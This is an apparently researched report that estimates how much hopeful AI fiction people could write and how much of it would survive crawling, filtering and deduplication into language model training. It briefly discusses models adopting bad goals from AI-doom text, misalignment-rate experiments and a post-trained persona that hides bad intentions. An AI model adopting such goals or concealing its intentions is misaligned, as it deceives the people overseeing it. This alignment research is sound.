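# How much hopeful AI fiction people can write, measured against the text language models are trained on

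## The proposal and the quantities needed to test it

Hopeful AI fiction is fiction in which an AI character behaves well towards people. Since 2025, some bloggers, researchers and funders have discussed producing it in bulk and putting it on the open web, hoping that AI companies will train language models on it and that the models will behave better as a result. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns how to continue text by training on a very large collection of examples. That collection already includes many stories in which an AI betrays, harms or overthrows people (AI-doom fiction), and supporters of the proposal want to raise the proportion of hopeful stories.

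Whether people could write enough hopeful AI fiction to change a model's behaviour depends partly on how much they write, how much of it ends up in the model's training data, how much other text that data contains, and what amount has changed a model's behaviour in experiments.

### How a story could reach a model

The survival rate is the fraction of published text that gets through crawling and filtering. If someone posts a short story on a public blog, a crawler (a program that follows links and copies pages) may or may not visit. If it does, the people assembling a training collection run the copy through filters that remove spam, badly formatted pages and near-duplicates of text they already have.

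Developers split the surviving text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads as units. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model works through the collection and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. This produces a "base model", which can read a piece of text and finish it, as *LLMs roleplay characters* explains. Many developers add midtraining, a shorter stage that uses selected, higher-quality text. Post-training comes last and turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it on example conversations and rewarding the right kind of answers.

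The story's influence, if it has any, comes from the prediction task. To continue detective stories well, a model has to learn how fictional detectives tend to act, and the same goes for AI characters. When a company later gives the model an instruction such as "you are an AI assistant", the model has to continue a text whose main character is an AI, and what it learned about AIs may affect what it writes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution over good and bad behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular persona. They suspect that AI discourse, meaning all text about AI systems from novels to technical papers on misbehaviour, shapes this prior. On that view, one more story about a trustworthy AI would move the prior very slightly towards good behaviour.

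Any step in this chain can fail. A crawler may never collect the page, or a filter may remove it. The model may learn that AIs in short stories are kind without carrying any of this over to the assistant it later plays. Post-training may override any effect the story had.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal grew out of a worry about text that describes AI behaving badly. In March 2025, Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) that a powerful model trained to predict blog posts about powerful models having bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies at small scale and, if the results held up, persuade an industry laboratory to apply them. One remedy was upweighting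 positive data. Upweighting means showing a model some text more often than it naturally occurs, usually by repeating it, and only a developer can do that.

Turner did not ask pessimists to stop writing. After a reader raised the point, he added a disclaimer to *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* saying that self-censorship would probably be too small to make a difference among the trillions of other tokens. By the same reasoning, adding one hopeful story would presumably make no more difference than leaving out a doom story of the same length, unless a developer upweights it. Turner also called the whole effect "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

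Three months after Turner's essay, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) developed the worry in a more literary essay, *the void*. It argued that developers had specified the assistant character very thinly at the start, and that models filled in the rest partly from what people write about language models. In the discussion that followed, the blogger called the existing discourse "extremely lopsided" because people imagine in great detail how an AI might harm them but treat the virtues they would like it to have as an afterthought. The proposed remedy was a positive vision with something like the narrative appeal of the disaster scenarios, without censoring those scenarios. One commenter proposed writing contests about the relationships people could have with AIs. Another pointed out that some people in the circle around the pseudonymous researcher janus had already been deliberately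 trying to get positive material about AI into training data, so the idea is older than either essay.

The best-known version of the proposal began as a joke. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, also worked with the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about dangerous AI. Critics had told the group that its scenarios might help cause what they described. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replied that post-training matters much more than pretraining, and that anything the group writes is "a drop in the ocean". It added that if the critics were right, this would be good news, because people could give an AI a million stories about AIs behaving well.

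In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander retold the remark with a different number while discussing a $5,000 grant to Aaron Silverbook. He wrote that if the worry were true, "a few thousand books about AI behaving well" would solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. "At the time, I thought I was joking", he added. Silverbook had offered to generate several thousand such books by machine, "on the off chance that this helps". In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook credited nostalgebraist with the underlying vision.

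### Counting the text

Neither post converts a million stories or a few thousand books into tokens, the common unit for comparing them with a training run. A rule of thumb for English is 4 tokens for every 3 words, so nostalgebraist's essay, at about 17,000 words, is roughly 23,000 tokens. The true ratio varies with the text and with how a given model splits it.

Two quantities describe how much of a given kind of text a model sees. The dose is the number of tokens of that kind in a training stage, repeats included. The share is the dose as a fraction of all tokens the model sees in the stage, again with repeats:

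share = (tokens written × survival rate × number of times shown) ÷ tokens seen in the stage

The dose is the numerator of the share, and it can change while the share stays the same. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of machine-written AI discourse to a pretraining stage of 500 billion, and 500 million to a midtraining stage of 50 billion. The share was about 1% both times, but the first dose was ten times the second. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on an entire collection twice doubles the dose of everything in it without changing any share.

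Two hypothetical examples with round numbers illustrate the formula. The example contest brings in 100 stories of 5,000 words each, which is 500,000 words or about 0.67 million tokens. The example mass drive is a campaign that brings in 10,000 stories of the same length, or about 67 million tokens.

Take the contest first, and assume a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens. Assume also that every story survives (a survival rate of 1) and that the model sees each one once. Then

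share = (666,667 × 1 × 1) ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000044, or about 0.0000044%.

That is one token in roughly 22 million. The table shows the same calculation for the mass drive and for the two versions of Alexander's remark. Alexander gave no lengths, so the books are assumed to be 5,000 novels of 100,000 words each, the length Silverbook planned for, and the stories are assumed to be as long as those in the contest.

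| Text | Words | Tokens | Share of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example contest | 0.5 million | 0.67 million | 0.0000044% |
| Example mass drive | 50 million | 67 million | 0.00044% |
| "A few thousand books" | 500 million | 670 million | 0.0044% |
| One million stories | 5 billion | 6.7 billion | 0.044% |

On these assumptions, the second version of the joke would require a tenth as much text as the first, which is still ten times as much as the mass drive.

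None of the inputs in the table is a measurement. The conversion from words to tokens is the smallest problem, since a ratio anywhere between 1.2 and 1.5 tokens per word would put the contest between 0.60 and 0.75 million tokens. The survival rate matters far more. Full survival is the best case, and if only one story in ten survived, the contest's share would fall to 0.00000044%. A developer could make up that loss by showing the model each surviving story ten times, since the factors in the numerator are multiplied together. The formula does not account for whether a model learns as much from ten readings of one story as from one reading each of ten stories.

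### Why a tiny share does not settle the question

It is tempting to stop at 0.0000044% and call the proposal hopeless. That would be too quick, for several reasons.

The full 15 trillion tokens may be the wrong thing to compare with, because most of a training collection has no bearing on how an AI character acts, such as recipes, product pages and computer code. If a model playing an AI draws mainly on training text about AIs, the better denominator is that text, or perhaps only AI fiction, and both are much smaller. Silverbook guesses that there are about a billion words of AI fiction, which would make the contest 0.05% of the genre and the mass drive 5%. The guess is rough, but changing the denominator alone makes the contest's share about 10,000 times larger.

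Tokens also do not all count equally, and an example from the sceptics supports the proposal a little. The AI Futures Project points out that Claude, Anthropic's model, seems to share the company's interest in altruism and animal rights, although most people who write on the internet care less about either. According to the group, small details of post-training outweighed "all the text in the world". Yet post-training can be a very small part of what a model reads. In the work of Tice and colleagues, the example conversations came to about 4 billion tokens, after 550 billion tokens of earlier training. If less than 1% of the tokens can shape a model's behaviour more than all the rest, the share of tokens is a poor measure of influence. The comparison with fiction is limited, because post-training directly targets the assistant's behaviour and a short story on a blog does not.

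The stories' share also depends on when in training they are used. In a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens, the size Tice and colleagues used, the contest's share would be 0.0013% and the mass drive's 0.13%. Both are three hundred times the figures in the table, with no extra writing. But someone at an AI company would have to select the stories and add them to that stage.

Post-training can also undermine the proposal by erasing an effect of pretraining. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued this in reply to *the void*, using what he called a made-up toy model with only two personas, one good and one bad. He suggested that more discussion of misaligned AI in the pretraining text might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, and two bits would change the odds by a factor of four. In this model, post-training then applies many orders of magnitude more pressure,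 so the persona it favours wins whatever the starting odds were. If he is right, even a large share of hopeful fiction would have little effect on the finished assistant.

Another commenter answered that post-training can only select on what the model does during training. Many possible characters behave well there, including some that are hiding bad intentions, and the pretraining text may help determine which of them the model ends up with. This seems a fair objection to the toy model, which has one good persona and doesn't include a false one. It does not show that the effect is large. Tice and colleagues report that in their models the effects of pretraining text were weaker after post-training but did not disappear.

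The hardest thing to know is how the effect grows with the share. Tice and colleagues found that about 1% of text showing AIs behaving well cut the misalignment rate, the percentage of test scenarios in which a model picks the harmful action, from 45% to 9% in their base models. That share is more than twenty times the largest in the table. If the effect were proportional to the share, the contest would lower the rate by about 0.00016 percentage points and the mass drive by about 0.016, and no test would detect either. But proportionality is only an assumption. A model might need some minimum amount of text to change, in which case both examples would probably achieve nothing. Or the first few hundred documents might produce most of the effect and the millions after them little, in which case a contest with 100 entries would not be far short of the number that matters most.

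## How many tokens contests and writing drives produce

A crawler can only collect text that is online, and most writing contests put very little online. The Free Press (2026) reported that writers sent 7,806 entries to the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The magazine Granta published the five winning stories. If every entry was 5,000 words long, writers submitted about 52 million tokens, and Granta published about 33,000 of them. Any estimate of what contests could add to training data therefore needs to count the tokens people submit separately from the tokens that end up on the open web.

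### Entries and lengths

Contests for writing about AI have been much smaller, at least those with a public count. The AI Fables contest offered prizes of $1,500, $1,000 and $500 for short stories or outlines that would help readers understand the risks of advanced AI. It drew 33 to 40 submissions in about two months, depending on how they are counted. The judges ignored anything past the first 6,000 words, so 40 full-length entries would total 240,000 words, or 320,000 tokens. Many were probably shorter, since outlines were welcome and one of the commended entries was a poem. Assuming an average of 2,000 words, 33 entries would total 88,000 tokens. These figures exclude about 21 more stories and scripts from a writing retreat linked to the contest.

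A larger competition asked teams to design a hopeful world in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AI with general, human-like abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page lists 144 teams with 352 members and a prize purse of up to $100,000. Each entry included two pieces about a day in someone's life, each 750 to 1,000 words long, so the fiction alone came to between 288,000 and 384,000 tokens. Teams also wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045 and answered a set of questions in under 250 words each. If this extra material brought a typical entry to 5,000 words (again an assumption), the teams submitted about 960,000 tokens.

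In *Why AI Safety Needs More Science Fiction*, Alyssia Jovellanos proposed a contest for stories that avoid the usual AI rebellion. Her proposal led to a five-day writing course in January 2025 at BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety. More than 40 people applied, and the participants wrote over a dozen stories. Jovellanos doesn't give their lengths, but thirteen stories of 1,000 to 3,000 words would be 17,000 to 52,000 tokens.

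In the AI Futures Challenge of 2026, the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme offered $10,000 in prizes for realistic worlds in which AI has gone right. It promised to display every submission, so its gallery is the best evidence of how many there were. The gallery, on Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* page, runs to ten pages, with eight worlds on the first. If every page but the last also has eight, the gallery holds 73 to 80 worlds. There were probably fewer contest entries, because the gallery also includes work from people who took the accompanying course, and one of the eight visible worlds is a test submission. Entrants answered open-ended questions, and the contest page sets no word limit. Assuming 1,000 to 4,000 words per world, the whole gallery would come to 97,000 to 427,000 tokens.

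Two more contests from 2026 require a guess at the number of entries. Metagov, a self-described laboratory for digital self-governance, runs one of them, the Protopian Prize for short stories, with the Public AI Network. The novelist Karl Schroeder, one of the judges, explained in *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like* that the contest takes previously unpublished stories of 500 to 6,000 words in two categories and awards $5,000 to the winner of each. Submissions ran from 1 May to 31 July, according to the Protopian Prize's *Online Winners Showcase*. The organisers' own page, *The Fiction Contest*, does not give the number of entries.

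The nearest comparison is an established speculative fiction prize that received 652 entries, its record, according to North American Review's *Winners of the 2026 Kurt Vonnegut Speculative Fiction Prize* (2026). A new prize could easily attract fewer writers, though the prize money and well-known judges might attract more. The table below assumes 100 to 1,000 entries averaging 3,000 to 5,000 words, which gives 0.4 to 6.7 million tokens. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of entries.

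The Future Vision XPRIZE has by far the most money and asks for relatively little text. According to XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, entrants submitted a three-minute film or trailer showing a hopeful future, along with a treatment (a written outline of the film) of at most 12 pages. XPRIZE (2026) put the total prize fund at over $3.5 million, including $2.5 million in production funding to turn the winner's concept into a feature film. Neither announcement gives the number of entries. The table's estimate uses 300 to 3,000 entries with treatments of 1,000 to 4,000 words each, and its range is the least certain in the table.

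| Contest | Entries | Limit per entry | Tokens submitted | Words published | Tokens published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fables | 33–40 | 6,000 words judged | 88,000–320,000 | 6,000–228,000 | 8,000–304,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | 144 | 2,000 words of fiction, plus timeline and answers | 288,000–960,000 | 30,000–100,000 | 40,000–133,000 |
| BlueDot course | Over 12 | Unknown | 17,000–52,000 | 3,000–8,000 | 4,000–11,000 |
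| Protopian Prize | 100–1,000 (assumed) | 6,000 words | 0.4–6.7 million | 12,000–24,000 | 16,000–32,000 |
| AI Futures Challenge | 73–80 (gallery estimate) | Unknown | 97,000–427,000 | 73,000–320,000 | 97,000–427,000 |
| Future Vision XPRIZE | 300–3,000 (assumed) | 12 pages and a three-minute film | 0.4–16 million | 0–1.35 million | 0–1.8 million |

Only the entry counts for AI Fables, the Future of Life Institute and BlueDot come from the people who ran or took part in the projects. Every token figure also depends on an assumed average length.

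Some of this text is not purely human work. XPRIZE and the AI Futures Challenge both allowed entrants to use AI tools. Yu, in *Award-Winning AI Literature*, reports that the organisers of Japan's Hoshi award received 2,107 entries in 2026 and counted 491 of them, or 23%, as partly AI-created. If other contests are similar, perhaps a quarter of their entries have some machine-written text in them. (The table leaves out contests meant for machine-written stories, such as the one covered in *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*.)

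### What reached the open web

The five written contests, leaving out XPRIZE, received between 0.9 and 8.4 million tokens and published between about 165,000 and 907,000 on the open web. The example contest, with every story online, comes to 670,000 tokens, so one contest of that kind might equal everything these five have published so far.

The published figures depend on how each organiser handled the entries. AI Fables entrants could post a link to a Google document in a public reply or send the story privately. The low figure counts only the three prizewinning stories that were public when the organisers announced the results, at 2,000 words each. The high figure counts 38 full-length entries and excludes two that the organisers described as not publicly available. The high figure is generous because a crawler may never collect a Google document, even if people can open it.

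The Future of Life Institute published its 20 finalists. Wagner, who also entered the contest, linked to and reviewed them in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. The low figure in the table covers only the finalists' fiction, and the high figure covers their whole entries. Jovellanos expected *Flash Fiction Magazine* to publish some of the BlueDot stories later in 2025, and the table assumes three to eight stories of 1,000 words each.

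Metagov's newsletter includes at least one Protopian story in full, Rosenbaum's *Heal the Game* (2026), which was the runner-up in one category. The table assumes that four stories are online, a winner and a runner-up in each of the two categories. If Metagov posted every entry instead, the contest would add between 25 and about 200 times as much text to the web. This would be far easier than finding 25 times as many writers. But many of the losing authors will want to send the same story to another contest, and contests like Protopian only take unpublished work.

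A large contest like XPRIZE can add almost no text. Some of the submitted films went on a YouTube playlist, but the treatments are working documents for judges and producers, and the table assumes they stay private. A three-minute film with constant narration has perhaps 450 words. If all 3,000 films in the high case had that much narration and someone put transcripts online, the contest would yield 1.8 million tokens. Without transcripts, it would yield only titles and descriptions.

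### Who the stories were for

Of the six, only the XPRIZE has a stated connection to training data, and the statement comes from another organisation. Existential Hope's *AI acts like a sci-fi villain because we trained it that way*, which introduces a podcast interview with XPRIZE founder Peter Diamandis, lists among its topics how the prize will generate optimistic science fiction "to train AI on". In its own announcement, XPRIZE gives a more traditional reason, that science fiction inspires the people who later build the technology. The prize could serve both purposes, but a film contest would be an odd way to spend the money if training data were the main one.

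AI Fables offered $3,000 in prizes and received at most 240,000 words that the judges would read. At the same rate, $3.5 million would bring in up to roughly 280 million words, or about 373 million tokens. This assumes that around 47,000 people would each write a full-length story for the same small chance of a prize, which seems doubtful. But even a tenth of that response would produce more text than the high estimate for all six contests together.

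The other five aimed at human readers. The Future of Life Institute wanted an alternative to dystopian media and hoped the worlds would inspire real projects. Jovellanos wanted to bring new people into AI safety. Existential Hope built its challenge around a course in thinking about the future. For the AI category of the Protopian Prize, Metagov asked in its *Seminar* announcement how laws and institutions could make AI serve human creativity and keep it from taking jobs. A writer could answer that question well without including an AI character.

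None of the six contests required an AI character that behaves well, so some of their text may not count as hopeful AI fiction. *Heal the Game* was an entry in the category for democratic institutions. The Future of Life Institute's day-in-the-life pieces follow an individual through 2045, and AI may be only part of the background. The AI Fables brief listed deception and arms races among its suggested topics. Its second-prize story describes a society that hands its decisions to a better-than-human adviser and comes to disaster through small mistakes. Some of these entries may well be closer to AI-doom fiction. If between a tenth and a half of the published text from the five written contests is hopeful AI fiction, which is only a guess, the total is between about 17,000 and 450,000 tokens.

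There is interest in writing more hopeful AI fiction. Finn (2026) argues in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* that developers cannot just remove bad examples from training data and that models "also need stories about robots behaving well". The stories he discusses do not belong in a count of writing from human contests, because Anthropic created them to train its own model.

### The ceiling from mass amateur writing

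Contest entries are a small part of what amateurs write. National Novel Writing Month (NaNoWriMo) challenged people to write 50,000 words of a novel every November. It began with 21 people in 1999. In 2006, participants wrote 982,495,939 words, according to Writers Write's *NaNoWriMo Final Word Count* (2006). McGraw-Hill Education's *NaNoWriMo* (2014) put the previous year's total at an estimated 2.8 billion words, from more than 400,000 people. That is about 3.7 billion tokens, over 5,000 times as many as the example contest produces.

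Most participants wrote much less than a novel. Pikes Peak Writers (2019) calculated that the 403,542 people who took part in 2018 would have written 20.2 billion words if everyone had finished. The 2013 total works out at about 7,000 words per person, a seventh of the 50,000-word goal, so at most 56,000 people (14%) can have reached it. For 2006, Writers Write reports nearly 13,000 finishers. At 50,000 words each, they would account for about 650 million words, two-thirds of that year's total, so a minority of participants probably wrote most of the text.

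Almost none of it went online through NaNoWriMo itself. People pasted their drafts into a web page that counted the words and then discarded the text, according to Hullender's *What Is NaNoWriMo?*. Nobody checked what they pasted in, so the counts also rested on trust. The 3.7 billion tokens are therefore evidence of how much a large and enthusiastic community can write in a month, but little evidence of how much it would publish. The nonprofit's director announced in March 2025 that it would close, according to the encyclopedia article *National Novel Writing Month*.

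Archive of Our Own (AO3), a free site for fan fiction and other fan works, is better evidence of how much people publish. In July 2026 its front page listed 17.88 million works and 11.14 million users. The Organization for Transformative Works, the nonprofit that runs the site, reported 2.1 million new works in one recent year. Converting works into words requires another assumption, the average length of a work. The site's volunteers included a word count for each work in a one-time data release, AO3 (2021), but the announcement gives no average. Fan fiction ranges from a hundred words to longer than most novels.

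If new works average 5,000 words, a year's worth would come to 10.5 billion words, or 14 billion tokens. Averages of 3,000 to 10,000 words would give 8.4 to 28 billion tokens. A crawler can't collect all of that text, because authors can restrict a work to logged-in users, and some works are pictures or audio.

The next table uses these totals to show how much of each community's writing would have to be hopeful AI fiction to reach 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. The AO3 column uses the average of 5,000 words, with the results for 10,000 and 3,000 words in brackets.

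| Target | Words | Stories of 5,000 words | Part of NaNoWriMo's 2013 total | Part of AO3's yearly new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 7.5 million | 1,500 | 0.27% | 0.07% (0.04–0.12%) |
| 100 million tokens | 75 million | 15,000 | 2.7% | 0.7% (0.4–1.2%) |
| 1 billion tokens | 750 million | 150,000 | 27% | 7% (4–12%) |

Ten million tokens looks achievable. It would take 1,500 stories, a little over twice as many as the Vonnegut prize received in 2026, and the organisers would have to publish all of them. One in every 1,400 works on AO3 would also be enough.

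A hundred million tokens is harder to reach. Fifteen thousand stories is nearly twice the number of entries to the Commonwealth prize, which accepts stories from dozens of countries and is much better known than any contest about AI. The example mass drive would also have to draw more stories than the prize does. It could still happen if an existing community took up the idea, since its 10,000 stories would equal less than 1% of AO3's new works.

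Hopeful AI fiction would have to become one of the most popular kinds of amateur writing to reach a billion tokens, or 750 million words. Participants in NaNoWriMo, then probably the world's largest writing event, wrote about 800 million words of fantasy in 2015, more than in any other genre. Hopeful AI fiction would need to be nearly as popular as fantasy was there, and its writers would have to post everything they wrote, including unfinished drafts.

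The percentages probably make all three targets look easier to reach than they are. People write fan fiction because they already love the characters, and NaNoWriMo participants chose their own subjects. If an organiser asked either group to write about trustworthy AIs, they would have to give up part of the reason they write. There is no good evidence on how many would agree. The closest thing to a test is the contests about AI and hopeful futures, and none with a public count reached 150 entries.

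A drive could run for several years, and its published stories would accumulate. AO3, for example, holds 17.88 million works, more than eight times the number added in a year. A campaign that added 10 million tokens a year would reach 100 million in a decade if the early stories stayed online and developers kept collecting them.

Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens in pretraining, still far more than anything in the table. To match that, people would have to write 750,000 stories of 5,000 words each, which is 36% of the number of works AO3 gains in a year. NaNoWriMo's entire 2013 output, in all genres, would fall about a quarter short.

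## How large training corpora are and how much published text reaches them

The AI Futures Project called its own writing "a drop in the ocean". The ocean could mean all the text on the web, a corpus (the text that remains after a developer filters the web), or the tokens a model reads during training, including repeats. The web is hundreds of times larger than some of the corpora that researchers have made from it. Only the tokens read in training belong in the formula for the share, but the sizes of the web and the corpora help show how much text never reaches training.

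### All the text on the web

The best-known estimate of the stock of human-written public text comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) multiplied the number of pages in Google's index (about 250 billion) by the plain text on an average page (about 7,000 bytes), then converted the total to tokens at four bytes per token. A later version of the paper puts the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The interval is wide mainly because nobody outside Google knows how many pages the index holds.

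The whole web, including pages that search engines don't reach, is larger still. Epoch estimated its size from the number of internet users instead of the number of pages. It estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and adding up the years gave about 3,100 trillion. At the 2024 rate, people upload as much text every 4 to 12 seconds as the example mass drive would produce in total.

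No developer trains on all of this. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages growing since 2007. Epoch estimates that the archive contains 130 trillion tokens, with an interval from 100 to 260 trillion.

### What remains after filtering

Filtering shrinks the archive enormously. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted 240 trillion tokens from everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023, and their recommended corpus, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 3.8 trillion of them, or 1.6%. (Their raw pool is larger than Epoch's estimate for the entire archive, probably because it contains many copies of the same pages.)

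How much text survives depends heavily on who filters it. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) filtered 96 snapshots of the same archive down to 15 trillion tokens. They also released FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token version restricted to educational text. The same story could therefore be in one public corpus and missing from another, even though both teams started with a copy of it.

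### What models read in training

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pretrained the smaller of its two new models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. Li and colleagues list 15 trillion for Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 8B. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data as well as its models, reports a much smaller pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens in *Olmo 3* (2025). It trained the smaller Olmo model on the full mix once and stopped training the larger one after 5.5 trillion tokens.

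A model can train on many more or many fewer tokens than its corpus contains. The institute had 8.14 trillion tokens of filtered web text and used 4.51 trillion. It had 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages but used 152 billion, so the model trained on the average page more than four times. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 2.5 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the mix. If every story from the mass drive were included, the stories would total just under 3% of the size of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks portion.

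OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish token counts for their leading models. Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers often treat their choices about data as closely guarded trade secrets. Even companies that release their models may disclose little about their training data. In a table comparing open-weight models, Li and colleagues put question marks in place of the training token counts for Mistral, Qwen-2 and Phi-3.

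Closed models may well train on more text than DeepSeek's. Villalobos and colleagues found that the datasets of notable language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year and that the largest held around 10 trillion tokens when they made their projection. Two more years of that growth would give nearly 60 trillion. DeepSeek's 33 trillion is well below this, so either growth has slowed or developers haven't published the sizes of the largest runs. The calculations below use 15 trillion tokens for a medium-sized run and assume 36 trillion, a little more than DeepSeek's count, for a large one. If a closed developer used 60 trillion, every share given for 36 trillion would fall by 40%.

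### Midtraining

Midtraining stages are far smaller. The Allen Institute used 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3, followed by another 50 or 100 billion combining long documents with more of the midtraining data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes mixes of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens for the previous generation. The 50 billion that Tice and colleagues used is therefore at the low end for open models, but not unusual.

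The table shows how much the result depends on the denominator. The figures assume that every story from the mass drive enters the training corpus and that a model is trained on each one once.

| Text counted | Tokens | The mass drive would be one token in |
|---|---|---|
| Whole web | 3,100 trillion | 47 million |
| Google's index | 510 trillion | 7.7 million |
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 2 million |
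| FineWeb corpus | 15 trillion | 225,000 |
| DCLM-Baseline corpus | 3.8 trillion | 57,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro pretraining | 33 trillion | 495,000 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 5.9 trillion | 89,000 |
| Olmo 3 midtraining | 100 billion | 1,500 |
| Smallest OLMo 2 midtraining mix | 50 billion | 750 |

The midtraining rows look promising, but only for stories that a developer selects. The Olmo team filled that stage with its best pretraining text and a large amount of material for mathematics, code, general knowledge and following instructions. The team considers a source for pretraining only if it has enough tokens to affect the model's abilities at that scale, and prefers to save small but valuable sources for midtraining. That rule would favour using a small collection of fiction in midtraining, and even the mass drive would be too small for pretraining. But the team chose data to improve test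 scores, not to shape how an AI character behaves, so it might not have counted hopeful AI fiction as valuable.

### Getting a story into the crawl

A 5,000-word story posted on a public website has about 6,700 tokens, or 27,000 bytes of plain text, roughly four times as much text as an average web page.

A crawler has to find a page before its text can reach a training corpus. Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens are about a quarter of the 510 trillion in Google's index, which suggests that an average indexed page has about a one in four chance of being in the archive. This estimate is very uncertain, because taking opposite ends of Epoch's intervals for the two figures gives anything from 5% to complete coverage. It also treats the archive as a representative sample of the indexed web, and a new contest site with few links to it could easily have a lower chance than average. But OpenAI and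 Anthropic run their own crawlers, which may still find a page that Common Crawl misses.

Website owners can also turn crawlers away, usually with a file called robots.txt that lists the crawlers they do not want. Compliance is voluntary, but the Allen Institute reports that the crawler it used to collect academic papers obeys these files and does not bypass paywalls. A story on a site that blocks AI companies may therefore never reach a training corpus, even if people can easily read it.

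A crawler may get only the opening paragraphs of a paywalled page. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by type of page. Their category for incomplete pages, which includes those that require payment or a login, held 0.9% of the tokens. This figure doesn't measure the proportion of pages with paywalls, because a cut-off page contributes few tokens and earlier filters discard many short pages.

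None of these papers measures how often blocked crawlers and paywalls keep fiction out. The one-in-four figure already includes some of this loss, since Google indexes many pages that Common Crawl cannot collect, so a large extra deduction would count it twice. The low case below assumes that a further fifth of stories are behind a paywall or login, and the high case assumes that none are.

When a story is posted also affects which models can train on it. The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 late in 2025 and used web pages collected up to the end of 2024. A story posted in January 2025 could not be in that training data, however good the site, but it could still be in a later model's if it stayed online.

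### Formatting filters

The largest measured cut comes early, when the Olmo team used simple rules to remove 84.6% of its initial 252.6 billion documents. The rules block spam and adult sites and drop pages that are very short or very long, or that contain too many symbols, too much internal repetition or common spam phrases. They also discard everything that a language detector does not recognise as English.

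This rate is a poor guide to a short story's risk of being filtered out, because most of the web is not in English, and much of the rest is menus, listings and advertising. A story in ordinary English paragraphs should pass nearly all of these rules, unless it is on a site blocklisted for also hosting adult fiction.

The later FineWeb filters are a better guide, because Penedo and colleagues applied them to text that had already passed similar rules. Three of them together removed about 22% of tokens:

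| A page goes if | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| At most 12% of its lines end with punctuation | 10.1% |
| At least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines | 12.5% |
| At least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.7% |

This filtering mostly leaves prose alone, but it can remove poems and film scripts. A poem with short, unpunctuated lines and a refrain could fail all three tests. The filters could therefore remove some entries to contests that accept verse or scripts, as AI Fables and its linked retreat did. The team rejected a stricter rule that dropped every line without closing punctuation, because that rule alone removed around 30% of tokens.

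After duplicates were removed, further processing cut FineWeb from 20 to 15 trillion tokens, a loss of 25%. The low case assumes that stories are no cleaner than average web text and applies the same loss to them. The high case assumes that 95% of stories are kept.

### Duplicate removal

The Olmo team found that 67% of the documents left after the formatting filters were exact copies of others, and that 23% of the rest were near-copies. Removing both took the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.8 billion. This hardly affects an original story, because the team kept one copy of each document. If an author posts a story on a blog and a contest site posts it too, one of the two copies should remain.

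Near-copies are harder to find, and the method might in principle catch stories that merely resemble each other. Penedo and colleagues broke each document into overlapping runs of five words and computed 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of 8. If two documents match on all 8 fingerprints in any group, the software treats them as duplicates. For two documents whose runs of words overlap by a fraction *s*, the standard formula for the probability of this is

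1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

With an overlap of 75% the probability is 77%, and with an overlap of 50% it is only 5%. Two people who answer the same contest prompt will share very few runs of five words, so their stories are safe from the filter. The filter is more likely to remove stories made by changing the names and a few details in a template.

The Olmo team also deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more inside documents, leaving at least one copy of each. If a contest put the same long introduction above every entry, this step would remove most copies of the introduction but keep the stories.

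More than one copy of a story can survive this step. Common Crawl visits many pages repeatedly, and Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens. When they removed duplicates across all the snapshots, only 4 trillion remained. Much of the FineWeb text is therefore present several times, and a story on a site that stays online for years might be too. The team kept the repeats because, in a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text that survived the stricter comparison was worse than the 90% it removed, with more advertising and lists of keywords. Pages that keep appearing in crawls apparently tend to be better.

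Both cases below assume that duplicate removal costs an original story nothing and that one copy remains.

### Quality filters and fiction

The last filter is usually a small model that scores each page, and it is probably the filter most likely to remove fiction. Its builders have to decide what counts as good text, and they generally judge the result by how well a model trained on the filtered text does on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

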